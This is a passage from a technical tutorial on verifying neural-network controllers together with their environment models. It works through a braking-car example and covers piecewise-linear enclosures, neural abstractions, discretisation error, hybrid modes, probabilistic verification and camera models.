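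A benchmark may already contain a simplified environment. LSNC-ReLU, for example, replaces a quadrotor's equations, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion, so the file contains only ReLUs. The 68 proofs are about this network, and they would carry over to the original equations only with a proven bound on the difference between the two.

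## Replace nonlinear functions by piecewise-linear enclosures

A solver limited to linear arithmetic cannot handle the drag term 0.05v², so the term must be replaced. As with the quadrotor benchmark, a proof about the replacement carries over to the original only with a proven bound on the difference. An enclosure builds this bound in. It replaces the nonlinear term with a new variable, which can take any value between two linear functions, one that is never above the term and one that is never below it. The true value is always among the allowed values, so if the looser model contains no violation, neither does the original.

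For the car, let s stand for v². For speeds between 2 and 4,

6v − 9 ≤ s ≤ 6v − 8

The lower line is the tangent to the curve at v = 3, and the upper line is the chord that joins its two ends. In SMT-LIB, the user adds these lines to the earlier braking query and writes s in the last assertion instead of v²:

```
(declare-const s Real)
(assert (>= s (- (* 6.0 v) 9.0)))
(assert (<= s (- (* 6.0 v) 8.0)))
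(assert (> (- v (* 0.5 u) (* 0.05 s)) 3.0))
```

No variable now multiplies another, so the logic changes from QF_NRA to QF_LRA, which Marabou and every general-purpose solver can handle. The ReLU stays exact. The next speed is highest when s is lowest, so the tangent gives v′ ≤ 2.783, the same bound as the polyhedron. The requirement v′ ≤ 3 therefore holds.

The new model also allows impossible behaviour. At v = 3 the square is 9, but s can take any value from 9 to 10, so the car can have as much drag as one travelling at 3.16. The extra drag doesn't prevent the proof here, which never uses the upper line. Proving that the car keeps a minimum speed would require that line.

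### Why a best fit is not enough

Replacing a curve with a single line can lead a solver to prove a false claim, even if the line fits the curve as closely as possible. The least-squares line for v² on this range is 6v − 26/3. With this line in place of the square, a solver finds that v′ never exceeds 2.767 and proves v′ ≤ 2.77, but the real car reaches 2.778. At the critical speed of 10/3, the line gives a square of 11.33 instead of 11.11, so the solver overestimates the drag and misses the violation.

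The line can be used once its error is known. The difference between v² and the line is (v − 3)² − 1/3, which lies between −1/3 and 2/3. Adding these two limits to the line gives the lower bound 6v − 9 and the upper bound 6v − 8 again.

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) raises the same objection to earlier work that verified controllers against models fitted to data. The original dynamics may have a counterexample even when the fitted model has none.

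### Tangents and chords

Most environment models contain longer formulas than v². OVERT, the method that Sidrane and colleagues developed, first breaks a formula into steps with one nonlinear input each. They give the example sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z lie between 1 and 2. It becomes

a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, result = sin c

The equation for c is already linear. The other three each need an enclosure, which requires a range for the input. The value of a lies between 1 and 4, and b lies between 0 and about 0.69, so c lies between about 1.31 and 6.

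If a curve bends upwards, as v² does, its chords lie above it and its tangents below. The reverse holds if it bends downwards. Sine bends both ways between 1.31 and 6, so OVERT splits the range at π, where the bend changes direction, and bounds each part separately.

OVERT then chooses the tangents and chords that leave the least area between the bound and the curve. On a fixed interval, the best tangent touches the curve at the midpoint. For a series of chords, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint should equal the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. This condition spaces the breakpoints evenly for v². For the exponential between 0 and 2, it puts a single breakpoint at about 1.16 instead of at the midpoint, 1, because the curve bends more sharply towards the right.

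A numerical routine finds these points. If it places a chord badly, the bound is looser than necessary but still on the correct side of the curve. Rounding, however, can push a line slightly across the curve, so OVERT moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount.

An enclosure is valid only on the range used to compute it. The car that starts at d = 8 and v = 4 slows to v = 1.2, where v² = 1.44. The chord 6v − 8 would require s ≤ −0.8 there, which excludes the true value. A solver that reused the enclosure for the next half-second could miss a real violation, so a tool must first find the new range of speeds and then build new bounds for it.

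### Products of two variables

For a product, the usual bounds are again the four McCormick inequalities, which come from multiplying quantities that cannot be negative. In the example of the driver's pedal p and the road's grip g, neither p nor g − 0.5 can be negative, so p(g − 0.5) ≥ 0. If r stands for the product pg, this rearranges to the linear assertion r ≥ 0.5p. A solver can use all four inequalities at once, whereas linear bound propagation has to choose between them or average them.

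The maximum error on either side is a quarter of the product of the two widths, which is why the error is 0.5 in the middle of the pedal and grip ranges. Splitting one range in half halves the error, and splitting both reduces it to a quarter.

A tool that treats v² as the product v × v gets the lower bounds 4v − 4 and 8v − 16, which are the tangents at the ends of the range rather than in the middle. These bounds give v′ ≤ 2.8, which is enough for the requirement but looser than 2.783.

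OVERT avoids products by rewriting them in terms of one-variable functions:

xy = exp(log x + log y)

This works only for positive numbers, so OVERT first shifts and scales the variables. Another identity, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, works for numbers of either sign. Rewriting replaces one product with two or three nonlinear terms, each with its own error.

### A spurious counterexample

Suppose the user now wants to prove the stricter claim v′ ≤ 2.78, which is true by a narrow margin. With one tangent and one chord, the solver still reports a violation at v = 10/3 and d = 10, with s = 11.

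To check the counterexample, the user puts v and d into the original equations. The square is 11.11, not 11, and v′ is 2.778. The counterexample is spurious because it assumes too little drag. Ruling it out does not prove the claim, since a different starting state might still break the limit. The user has to tighten the enclosure and run the verifier again.

One way is to split the range at v = 3 and use the tangent at each half's midpoint, v = 2.5 and v = 3.5. This gives v′ ≤ 2.563 on the slower half and v′ ≤ 2.779 on the faster half, which proves the claim.

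For v², the chord and the midpoint tangent on a piece of width w are w²/4 apart. (For other functions, the gap between each line and the curve is at most w²/8 times the largest second derivative.) The user can therefore calculate in advance how many pieces are enough. A single piece of width 2 has a gap of 1, which the equation of motion multiplies by 0.05, so the error in v′ is at most 0.05. The original requirement holds with a margin of 0.22, so one piece was certain to be enough. The stricter claim has a margin of only 0.0022, so this bound guarantees a proof only if the pieces are no wider than 0.42, which means using five. Two were enough because the tangent at 3.5 touches the curve close to the critical speed, where its error is far below the maximum.

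Another way is to add a tangent where the spurious counterexample occurred. The tangent at v = 10/3 is

s ≥ (20/3)v − 100/9

and with it the bound on v′ is exact. This refinement needs no split, because every tangent to v² lies below the curve everywhere.

Marabou does not tighten its own bounds on products, so the user, or a program around Marabou, has to run this loop.

### Encoding the pieces

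Chords are harder to combine than tangents. The chord from v = 2 to v = 3 lies above the curve only between those speeds, so the solver must know which piece it is on. In SMT-LIB an "or" does this:

```
(assert (>= s (- (* 5.0 v) 6.25)))
(assert (>= s (- (* 7.0 v) 12.25)))
(assert (or
  (and (<= v 3.0) (<= s (- (* 5.0 v) 6.0)))
  (and (>= v 3.0) (<= s (- (* 7.0 v) 12.0)))))
```

The first two assertions are the tangents, which always hold. For a curve that bends downwards, such as a square root, the chords are the lower bounds, so the "or" goes in the lower bound.

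A mixed-integer program uses a variable b that is 0 for the slower piece and 1 for the faster one. The "or" becomes

2 + b ≤ v ≤ 3 + b

s ≤ 5v − 6 + 2b

s ≤ 7v − 12 + 2(1 − b)

With b = 0, the first chord applies and the extra 2 makes the second one harmless. With b = 1, they change places.

Network verifiers that accept neither form may still accept maximum and minimum. OVERT can write the two chords as one expression,

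4 max(0, 3 − v) + 9 max(0, min(v − 2, 4 − v)) + 16 max(0, v − 3)

in which 4, 9 and 16 are the squares at the three breakpoints. Between two breakpoints the expression blends the two values in proportion, which traces the chord. Since a minimum can be written with a ReLU, the bound is itself a small ReLU network.

More pieces mean more cases, but they may increase solving time less than one would expect. Sidrane and colleagues found that solving time depended much more on the binary variables for the controller's neurons than on those for the dynamics, so they could use enough pieces to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%.

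OVERT was much faster than dReal, which handles nonlinear formulas directly, on two control problems. For 25 steps of an inverted pendulum, OVERT proved the property in 77 seconds, while dReal timed out after 12 hours. For 15 steps of TORA, a spring-mounted cart steadied by a rotating weight, OVERT needed 79 seconds and dReal about three and a half hours. The controllers had only 50 and 75 hidden neurons. dReal used the exact equations of motion but was slow at the case analysis that the ReLUs require.

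### Enclosing a function of several variables

OVERT gives every intermediate result its own variable and constraints, which can make the integer program very large. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertPoly, which bounds a function of several variables as a single object.

Suppose a car's position changes at the rate v cos θ, where v is its speed and θ is its heading. OvertPoly lays a grid over the possible speeds and headings and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides each grid rectangle into triangles and interpolates linearly within them. This produces a lower and an upper surface with the function between them, called a polyhedral enclosure. With three variables, OvertPoly uses tetrahedra instead of triangles, and with more variables it uses their higher-dimensional equivalents (simplices).

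The method builds these surfaces from bounds on one-variable functions. It bounds v and cos θ separately, extends both to the common grid and combines them. For addition, the tool adds the values at each grid point. For multiplication, the basic version takes the extreme values of both factors on each rectangle, multiplies them as intervals, and gives each grid point the loosest result from the rectangles around it. McCormick's inequalities give tighter bounds. Over five steps of a car model, they reduced the volume of the computed set of states by 56% and raised the running time from about 20 to 24 seconds.

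To encode the enclosure, the tool writes each state as a weighted average of grid points and uses binary variables to ensure that the weights belong to a single simplex. Applying the same weights to the stored values gives the lower and upper bounds. A simple encoding has one binary variable per simplex, but the tool can instead number the simplices in binary, so that 1,000 simplices need only ten variables. Binary numbering reduced the time for TORA from 520 to 354 seconds and for the car from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds. These modest savings fit the earlier finding that the controller accounts for most of the computation.

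Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the verifier based on OVERT. A smaller final set of states means a tighter analysis.

| Benchmark | State variables | OVERTVerify (s) | OvertPoly (s) | Extra volume of OvertPoly's final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 6 | 111 | 12 | 1.5% |
| TORA | 4 | 984 | 562 | 3.5% |
| Car with heading | 4 | 16,348 | 3,941 | 59% |

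OvertPoly was faster on all but the smallest problem. It lost the most precision on the car, whose equations multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. It solved the cruise control benchmark quickly in large part because it left out constraints that a given variable does not depend on. Each of the benchmark's six equations involves only two or three state variables, and without this pruning the run took 186 seconds.

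Grids require much more computation when one equation involves many variables, since a single cell in six dimensions has 64 corners. On a six-variable aircraft model, OvertPoly could encode 20 time steps together in under three hours, whereas OVERTVerify took longer than that for three steps. But OvertPoly's sets after 20 steps were several orders of magnitude larger.

The comparison with CORA, the zonotope tool, is less clear. In the OvertPoly experiments, CORA failed on both TORA and the car. *Closing the Loop*, by some of the same researchers, reports that CORA verified both, in 2 and 13 seconds. The failures are therefore probably due more to CORA's settings than to a weakness of zonotopes.

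Polyhedral enclosures can help verifiers work backwards as well as predict future states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same integer programs to find the states that could lead to a dangerous state.

### Making enclosures usable for linear bound propagation

Integer programs scale poorly to large controllers, so the fastest network verifiers propagate linear bounds instead. These verifiers need one lower and one upper linear function over a whole box, but a polyhedral enclosure has a different pair on every simplex. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues resolve this mismatch with a procedure called BART.

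BART picks a slope and raises a line with that slope until it touches the enclosure's lower surface. Suppose the lower bound on v² connects the points (2, 4), (3, 8) and (4, 16). With slope 6, the highest line that stays on or below all three points is 6v − 10. With slope 8, it is 8v − 16. Every slope gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the slope by gradient methods, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. For the upper surface, BART lowers a line until it touches. With several variables, the lines become planes.

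A single line cannot represent the kink at v = 3. The tool can recover it by splitting the enclosure there, since the lower bound is a single line on each half. An interface called RAIL passes the results to the bound propagation software, which treats the physics as another node in the computation graph. CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound algorithm, determines when to split an enclosure and when to split a neuron.

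Another test compared BART with relaxing each elementary operation separately, as alpha-beta-CROWN does. On the car with a heading, after 15 steps without splitting, relaxing each operation separately gave a set about 3.3 times smaller but took 88 seconds, compared with 12 for BART. Whether BART's looser bounds save time overall depends on how much splitting they require later.

### Training a network to imitate the dynamics

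The enclosures so far are derived from the formula for the dynamics f. A user can instead train a small ReLU network N to imitate f and then prove that the two never differ by more than some number ε on the range of interest. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) calls the network together with its proven error bound a neural abstraction.

For the square of the car's speed, a suitable network is

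N(v) = 5v − 6.125 + 2 ReLU(v − 3)

The network's output N(v) stays within 0.125 of v² for all speeds from 2 to 4. The verifier replaces v² with N(v) + e, where e is an unknown error between −0.125 and 0.125. This gives v′ ≤ 2.779, the same bound as splitting the range at v = 3, because N(v) lies midway between the tangents and the chords.

The user can also account for the error in the requirement instead of the model, as Abate notes for formal abstractions in general. An error of 0.125 in v² changes v′ by at most 0.00625, so the user can drop e and prove that the car with N(v) in place of v² stays below 2.78 − 0.00625 = 2.77375. This holds because the car's highest next speed is 2.773.

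Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train the network on sample points, then use dReal to search the whole range for a point where the error exceeds ε. If dReal finds one, they add it and other nearby points to the training data and resume training. If there is none, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the abstraction, so a safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original system. However, a violation in the abstraction may not occur in the original system.

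The nonlinear formula appears only in the query about the error. That query contains no controller and no time steps, so solving it can be much easier than verifying the whole closed loop with dReal. Training needs only values of f, not its derivatives, so the method can also handle functions such as the square root near zero, where the slope grows without bound and derivative-based methods fail.

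Abate and colleagues tested their method on six continuous-time systems, using networks with 10 to 28 neurons, and verified all six. Flow\*, an established tool that approximates motion with polynomials, verified only two of them, but did so faster. It took 1.3 seconds on a jet engine model, while the neural abstraction took 215. The neural method is therefore most useful where the standard tools fail. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to piecewise-constant and smooth networks. A solver limited to linear arithmetic can use only the piecewise-constant and ReLU versions.

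Proving the error bound took most of the time, and dReal struggled with larger networks. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace dReal with linear enclosures and Marabou. They divide the range into boxes and, in each box, enclose f between two parallel linear functions, built from the slope of f at the centre and a bound on the remaining error. Marabou then searches for a point where the network could be more than ε away from f. If it finds one, the program computes the true value of f there. The network fails the bound if the violation is real; otherwise, the program splits the box. They chose Marabou because it accepts conditions that relate a network's inputs to its outputs, which most verifiers do not.

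On ten systems with networks of three 64-neuron layers, this method proved every error bound in under 100 seconds, including one for a spacecraft model with seven state variables. dReal finished two of the ten within an hour. On one of those two, a water tank, dReal took 459 seconds and this method took 0.56 seconds.

A low average error does not prove that a network stays within tolerance everywhere. In the same work, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network to predict 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on the validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, below the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier still found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance. It certified 99.03% of the range, so a user could rely on the network if the system stays within that part.

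## Convert continuous time, switching, chance and sensing

The equation used so far, v′ = v − 0.5u − 0.05v², only approximates the car's motion because it holds drag constant during each half-second step. Real drag weakens continuously as the car slows down, and even the tightest enclosure of v² doesn't correct this error. Environments can also switch between modes or behave randomly, and the network may receive only camera images of them. Each of these features needs its own conversion, and a careless conversion can let a verifier prove something false.

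### Euler steps

In continuous time, differential equations describe motion by giving rates of change. While the car holds its braking at u, its distance to the obstacle falls at the rate v and its speed falls at the rate u + 0.1v². Euler's method is the simplest way to turn these equations into a half-second step. It computes the rates at the start of the step and assumes that they stay the same until the end. The two equations used for the car until now came from this method.

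A car travelling at v = 4 has its brake off if the obstacle is at least 12 metres away. Drag initially slows the car at a rate of 1.6, so Euler's method gives a speed of 4 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.2 after half a second. The exact solution of the differential equation, v/(1 + 0.1vt) after t seconds, gives 4/1.2 = 3.333. Euler's method underestimates the speed because it holds drag constant during the step, while real drag weakens as the car slows. This error is unsafe when checking a speed limit, since a verifier could prove that the car is below 3.3 at the end of the step when it is not. The error in distance is on the safe side, because Euler's method moves the car 2 metres closer to the obstacle when it really moves 1.82.

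Most differential equations have no convenient exact solution, so the user has to bound the error instead. By Taylor's theorem, a single Euler step of length h is wrong by at most h²/2 times the largest second derivative during the step. With the brake off, the second derivative of the speed is 0.02v³. It is largest at the start, where it equals 1.28, so the error is at most 0.125 × 1.28 = 0.16. The second derivative is also positive, so the true speed is never below Euler's. The sound version of the step is therefore

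v′ = v − 0.05v² + r, with r between 0 and 0.16

and it puts the car's speed between 3.2 and 3.36.

Braking makes the error larger. With the brake held at u, the bound on r becomes 0.025uv + 0.0025v³, which reaches 0.56 at d = 8 and v = 4. If the user allowed an error of 0.56 everywhere, the upper bound on v′ would rise from 2.778 to 3.338 and the proof would fail. If the user keeps the bound as a formula, v′ is at most 2.870. The true maximum is 20/7, or about 2.857, again at d = 10 and v = 10/3. The requirement v′ ≤ 3 therefore holds in continuous time too, but with a margin of 0.14 instead of 0.22. The stricter claim v′ ≤ 2.78, proved with two tangents in the previous section, is false in continuous time.

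Shorter steps reduce the error. Five Euler steps of a tenth of a second take the car from 4 to 3.312. The brake stays constant during the half-second, so the user does not have to copy the network, but each step needs its own copy of the drag term and its own enclosure.

Sasaki and colleagues derive the benchmarks of the 2026 closed-loop competition in continuous time and define the discrete-time versions by Euler steps, without an error bound. A proof about a discrete version does not carry over to the differential equation unless someone adds a term for the Euler error. There is often a natural place for this term. For example, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds an unknown disturbance to the rate of change in each Euler step. A disturbance between 0 and 0.32 would account for an error of up to 0.16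 after half a second.

Discrete-time models also leave out what happens between steps. If each step is half a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres between checks, so it could pass through a narrow obstacle without the verifier detecting the collision.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model bounds the solution of a differential equation at every moment of a time step. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a polynomial together with an error interval, chosen so that the true value always equals the polynomial plus some number in the interval. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, and the new interval must cover each polynomial's range times the other model's error interval, plus the product of the two intervals.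 Tools usually also replace the terms above a chosen degree with a bound, which they add to the interval.

To carry a Taylor model over a step, a tool can use Picard iteration, which starts by rewriting the differential equation as an integral. For the car at v = 4 with the brake off,

v(t) = 4 − 0.1 × (the integral of v² from 0 to t)

The tool puts a guess for v into the right-hand side and gets a better guess out. If it starts with the constant 4, it gets 4 − 1.6t, which is Euler's step. Two more rounds, keeping powers up to the third, give

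p(t) = 4 − 1.6t + 0.64t² − 0.256t³

which is 3.328 at half a second.

The tool then needs an error interval, which it can find by guessing and checking. Suppose it guesses −0.003 to 0.007. It substitutes p plus any error in this interval into the right-hand side and bounds the difference between the result and p. This difference is between about −0.0028 and 0.0069, which is inside the guess. The right-hand side therefore maps every speed curve in the band around p back into the band, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the band also contains the true solution. The speed after half a second is between 3.325 and 3.335. If the result had fallen outside the guess, the tool would have tried a wider interval or a shorter step.

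The same calculation works for a range of starting speeds. With v as the starting speed, the polynomial at half a second is

v − 0.05v² + 0.0025v³ − 0.000125v⁴

The first two terms are Euler's step, and the third is the earlier error bound, which is 0.16 at v = 4. The result is still a polynomial in the starting state, so the next step can use it and keep the dependence between speed and distance. The network has to be handled separately. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool based on alpha-beta-CROWN, combines Taylor models of the physics with linear bounds on the network, while JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

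The error intervals grow from step to step, and once they are large, Taylor models are hardly better than boxes. Shrink wrapping slows this growth by replacing a Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval. In its simplest form, a speed between 3.325 and 3.335 becomes 3.33 + 0.005e, where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. This form discards the speed's relation to the other variables, so it works badly when there are many variables.

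Le and colleagues refined the technique for controllers that choose each action by gradient descent. Without it, the bounds became too loose to verify either of their two examples. Analyzing five seconds of motion with the refined technique took 4,237 seconds for a planar quadcopter and 19,570 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart. The range of starting positions was also very small, only 0.00001 metres either way for the quadcopter. Their controllers use Euler steps to predict the future, but these need no error term because the controller's software itself computes them.

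### Sample-and-hold control

The car's model also assumes that the network reads the state at the start of each half-second and that the brake then stays fixed until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. If the brake followed the network's output continuously, the car would behave differently, even with the same network and physics.

From d = 10 and v = 4, the network outputs u = 2. If the car holds this braking for half a second, it slows to about 2.48. If the braking is updated continuously, it eases from 2 to about 0.5 as the car slows, and the speed after half a second is about 2.93. The claim v′ ≤ 2.9 is therefore true only when the braking is held. The error can also go the other way, because a controller that is stable when it acts continuously can overshoot if it has to hold each action for too long.

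This difference changed a verdict in the 2026 closed-loop competition. The single-pendulum benchmark has a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds and must bring the pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and found a run in which the pendulum reaches the range too late. All four results can be correct, because immrax analyzed a different system. Its proofs about other benchmarks also apply only to continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues also mention different outcomes on the attitude-control benchmark, but immrax's results table records a violation there, while the accompanying text reports a proof.

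One reason to study continuous control is that frequent updates make verification harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analyzed a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and counted those from which their analysis showed that it stays on the runway:

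| Updates per second | Cells shown to be safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The analysis adds some error at every update, so at 100 updates per second the error eventually becomes too large for the result to be useful, even though the aircraft is no more dangerous at that rate. For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this by replacing the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error range. A tool for differential equations can then treat the controller as part of the physics.

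The 84% share of safe cells is not yet proved, because the error ranges were estimated from samples. Attempts to prove the ranges with alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum timed out or crashed for about 80% of the cells, even though alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 12 hours. Each query compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, a condition that many verifiers do not accept directly. In a few of the cells that the tools did settle, the error went about 5% beyond the estimated range. Widening all the ranges by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%, but most of the wider ranges also remained unproved.

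### Switching between modes

Euler's equations can also make the braking car drive backwards. At d = 2 and v = 3, the network outputs u = 7, and the next speed is 3 − 3.5 − 0.45 = −0.95. Real brakes no longer change the car's speed once it has stopped. In a discrete-time model, the user can write the next speed as max(0, v − 0.5u − 0.05v²), which any verifier that supports ReLU and the square can handle.

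The usual way to describe switching in continuous time is a hybrid automaton. It has modes, each with its own differential equations, and conditions called guards that determine when the system changes mode. The car has a "moving" mode and a "stopped" mode, and the guard between them is v = 0. A gearbox would have one mode for each gear. The state can also jump when a guard is met, as when a ball bounces and its velocity reverses.

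An SMT solver can represent the mode with Boolean variables and join the modes' equations with "or". A set-based tool has to find the part of the set that reaches the guard. Le and colleagues mention domain contraction, a method for Taylor models that narrows the ranges of the polynomial's variables to the values that can satisfy the guard. The tool can then follow the pieces separately, which is precise but can double their number at every step. It can also merge them into one larger shape, which is faster but less precise. A common mistake is to check the guard only at the end of each step. The modelled car might then stop early in a half-second step but keep braking until the step ends.

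VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark from the first section, has many discrete choices. Its state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft, the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, and the previous advisory. There are nine advisories, such as "do not climb" and "clear of conflict", and nine networks. The previous advisory determines which network runs. That network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

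The formula for one step is an "or" over these choices. For example, "do not climb" wins if its score is at least as high as each of the other eight, which takes eight linear inequalities. The inequalities should allow ties, because using "greater than" instead of "at least" would leave out every state in which two advisories tie for the highest score, and the verifier would miss any violation there.

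The pilot then chooses an acceleration. After "clear of conflict" it can be −g/8, 0 or g/8, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot also has up to three options after four of the other advisories, including "do not climb", and only one after the remaining four. Starting from "clear of conflict", there are 19 possible combinations of advisory and acceleration in the first second. Even if the advisory stayed at "clear of conflict", the pilot could choose from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations over the next ten seconds.

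A tool could cover all of these with one interval of accelerations, from −g/8 to g/8. This is sound because it only adds possible accelerations, but after ten seconds it would widen the range of possible altitudes by about 400 feet, twice the height of the zone the aircraft must avoid.

The requirement applies to every choice the pilot can make, but none of the tools in the 2026 competition covered them all. The organizers let tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle option, or always picks the "worst" one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both strategies, with the same results:

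| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle option | "Worst" option |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Each violation also breaks the full requirement, because the pilot is allowed to fly that way. The proofs are weaker because, even at −19.5, they cover only two strategies. The option that looks worst now may not be worst after ten seconds, since it can lead the network to give different advice.

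Copying the published model literally would introduce two more errors. Sasaki and colleagues give the advised climb rates in feet per second, but the correct unit is feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. In their text, the time until the encounter falls by one each second, but the printed equation adds one.

### Bounded disturbances

If the user knows only the limits of a disturbance, the disturbance becomes an extra input, like the gust of wind in the section on queries. Over several steps, a changing disturbance needs a new variable for each step, while an unknown constant, such as the car's mass, needs one variable shared by all steps.

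Treating a changing disturbance as an unknown constant can make a proof narrower than it seems. The competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, has an error in the acceleration between −0.0001 and 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers every steady error in the range but not one that changes over time. A changing disturbance can be worse than a steady one. For example, small pushes in time with a swing's motion move it much farther than a steady push of the same strength.

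The opposite mistake, letting a constant vary between steps, is safe but makes proofs harder. If each step has its own variable for the car's mass, the verifier also has to cover runs in which the mass changes as the car drives.

### Chance

Ordinary verifiers can't represent probability. The simplest conversion is to treat a random quantity, such as a wind gust, as a bounded disturbance, so the verifier assumes the worst possible value every time. The user then doesn't need to know the probabilities or whether successive gusts are independent, but the conversion discards this information when it is available.

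The conversion discards, among other things, the probability of a violation. Suppose a random gust adds between 0 and 0.1 to the car's next speed and the limit is 2.8. In the half-second model, the car reaches 2.778 in still air, so the strongest gust takes it over the limit. The verifier reports the same violation whether such gusts come every minute or once a century.

Replacing chance with worst-case choice can also make a true statement false in the model. If a radio link loses each message with probability one half, a message sent repeatedly will eventually get through with probability 1. A worst-case link can lose every message, so a verifier would find that the message may never arrive.

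For an unbounded distribution, the user can combine the two approaches. Suppose the gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In the half-second model, the requirement v′ ≤ 3 holds for every gust up to 0.22, and a stronger gust has a probability of about 4 in a million. Even this risk may be too high, because an hour of driving has 7,200 half-seconds, and if each carried this risk, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as about 3%.

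To calculate with probabilities directly, the user can divide the states into cells and work out how likely the car is to move from each cell to each of the others. This probability depends on where in the cell the car starts, so the user records it as an interval. For example, a cell might contain the states with d = 10 and v from 3.2 to 3.3, and the gust might be equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability that the car's speed exceeds 2.8 after half a second is 0 if the car starts at v = 3.2 and 0.28 if it starts at v = 3.3, so the interval is 0 to 0.28. If the user splits the cell at v = 3.25, the interval for the faster half narrows to 0.11 to 0.28.

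The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to within a range. Abate describes how such models account for abstraction error, so the final answer is still sound. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm analyze finite models with probabilities, and such tools can bound the chance of a violation over many steps. The main difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

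A supermartingale certificate does not need the cells. For a safety requirement, it is a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one pound, plays fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 pounds.

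Someone has to find this function, and the verifier must then check an average instead of a single next state. For polynomials, the average often has a simple formula. For example, the evenly distributed gust w has mean 0 and variance 0.0033, so the average of (v + w)² is v² + 0.0033. This formula contains no randomness, so a solver for polynomial arithmetic can handle it. The average of a neural network's output usually has no such formula, so the user has to bound it.

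### Replacing a sensor by a bounded error

The braking network has so far received the exact distance and speed. Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by an unknown amount e, so that the network computes ReLU(3v − (d + e)). The user makes e another input, with its own limits. Only the network should receive d + e. If the equations of motion also use it, the model describes an obstacle at a different distance instead of a sensor error.

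The car is in most danger when the sensor overestimates the distance, because the network then brakes too late. In the half-second model, the requirement v′ ≤ 3 holds for overestimates of up to 1.03 metres. With the exact solution of the differential equation, the limit is 0.59 metres. Euler's error in the speed was less than 0.1 at the worst point, but it nearly doubles the sensor error that the car appears to tolerate.

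Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used this conversion for a taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and chose limits that contained a given share of them. They then used a grid of states to find those from which errors within these limits could force the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. From its starting position, the aircraft was safe for limits that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% it was no longer safe, although it was safe with some other settings of the steering formula.

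This proof does not model the camera or the network that reads its images. The guarantee covers any estimate within the limits, and the only evidence that the network stays within them comes from the test images. The 99.68% figure is a share of images, not of journeys. If the aircraft used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error beyond the limits, though not every such error would lead to an accident.

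Random testing would have been a poor substitute for calculating the worst case. In a second study, with a rover whose position error grows while it drives in the dark, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each state on a grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the exact calculation found, presumably because random errors seldom stay in the worst direction.

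### Replacing a camera by a generative network

The other way to model a camera is to train a network that turns a state into an image. The user places this network in front of the controller, so the combined network maps a state to an action. The verifier can then treat it like any other network, and the proof still covers the controller's image processing.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) models the view from a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two further numbers, called latent variables, which stand for everything else that changes the view, such as which runway markings are visible. The training data were 10,000 simulated images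 from one 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels.

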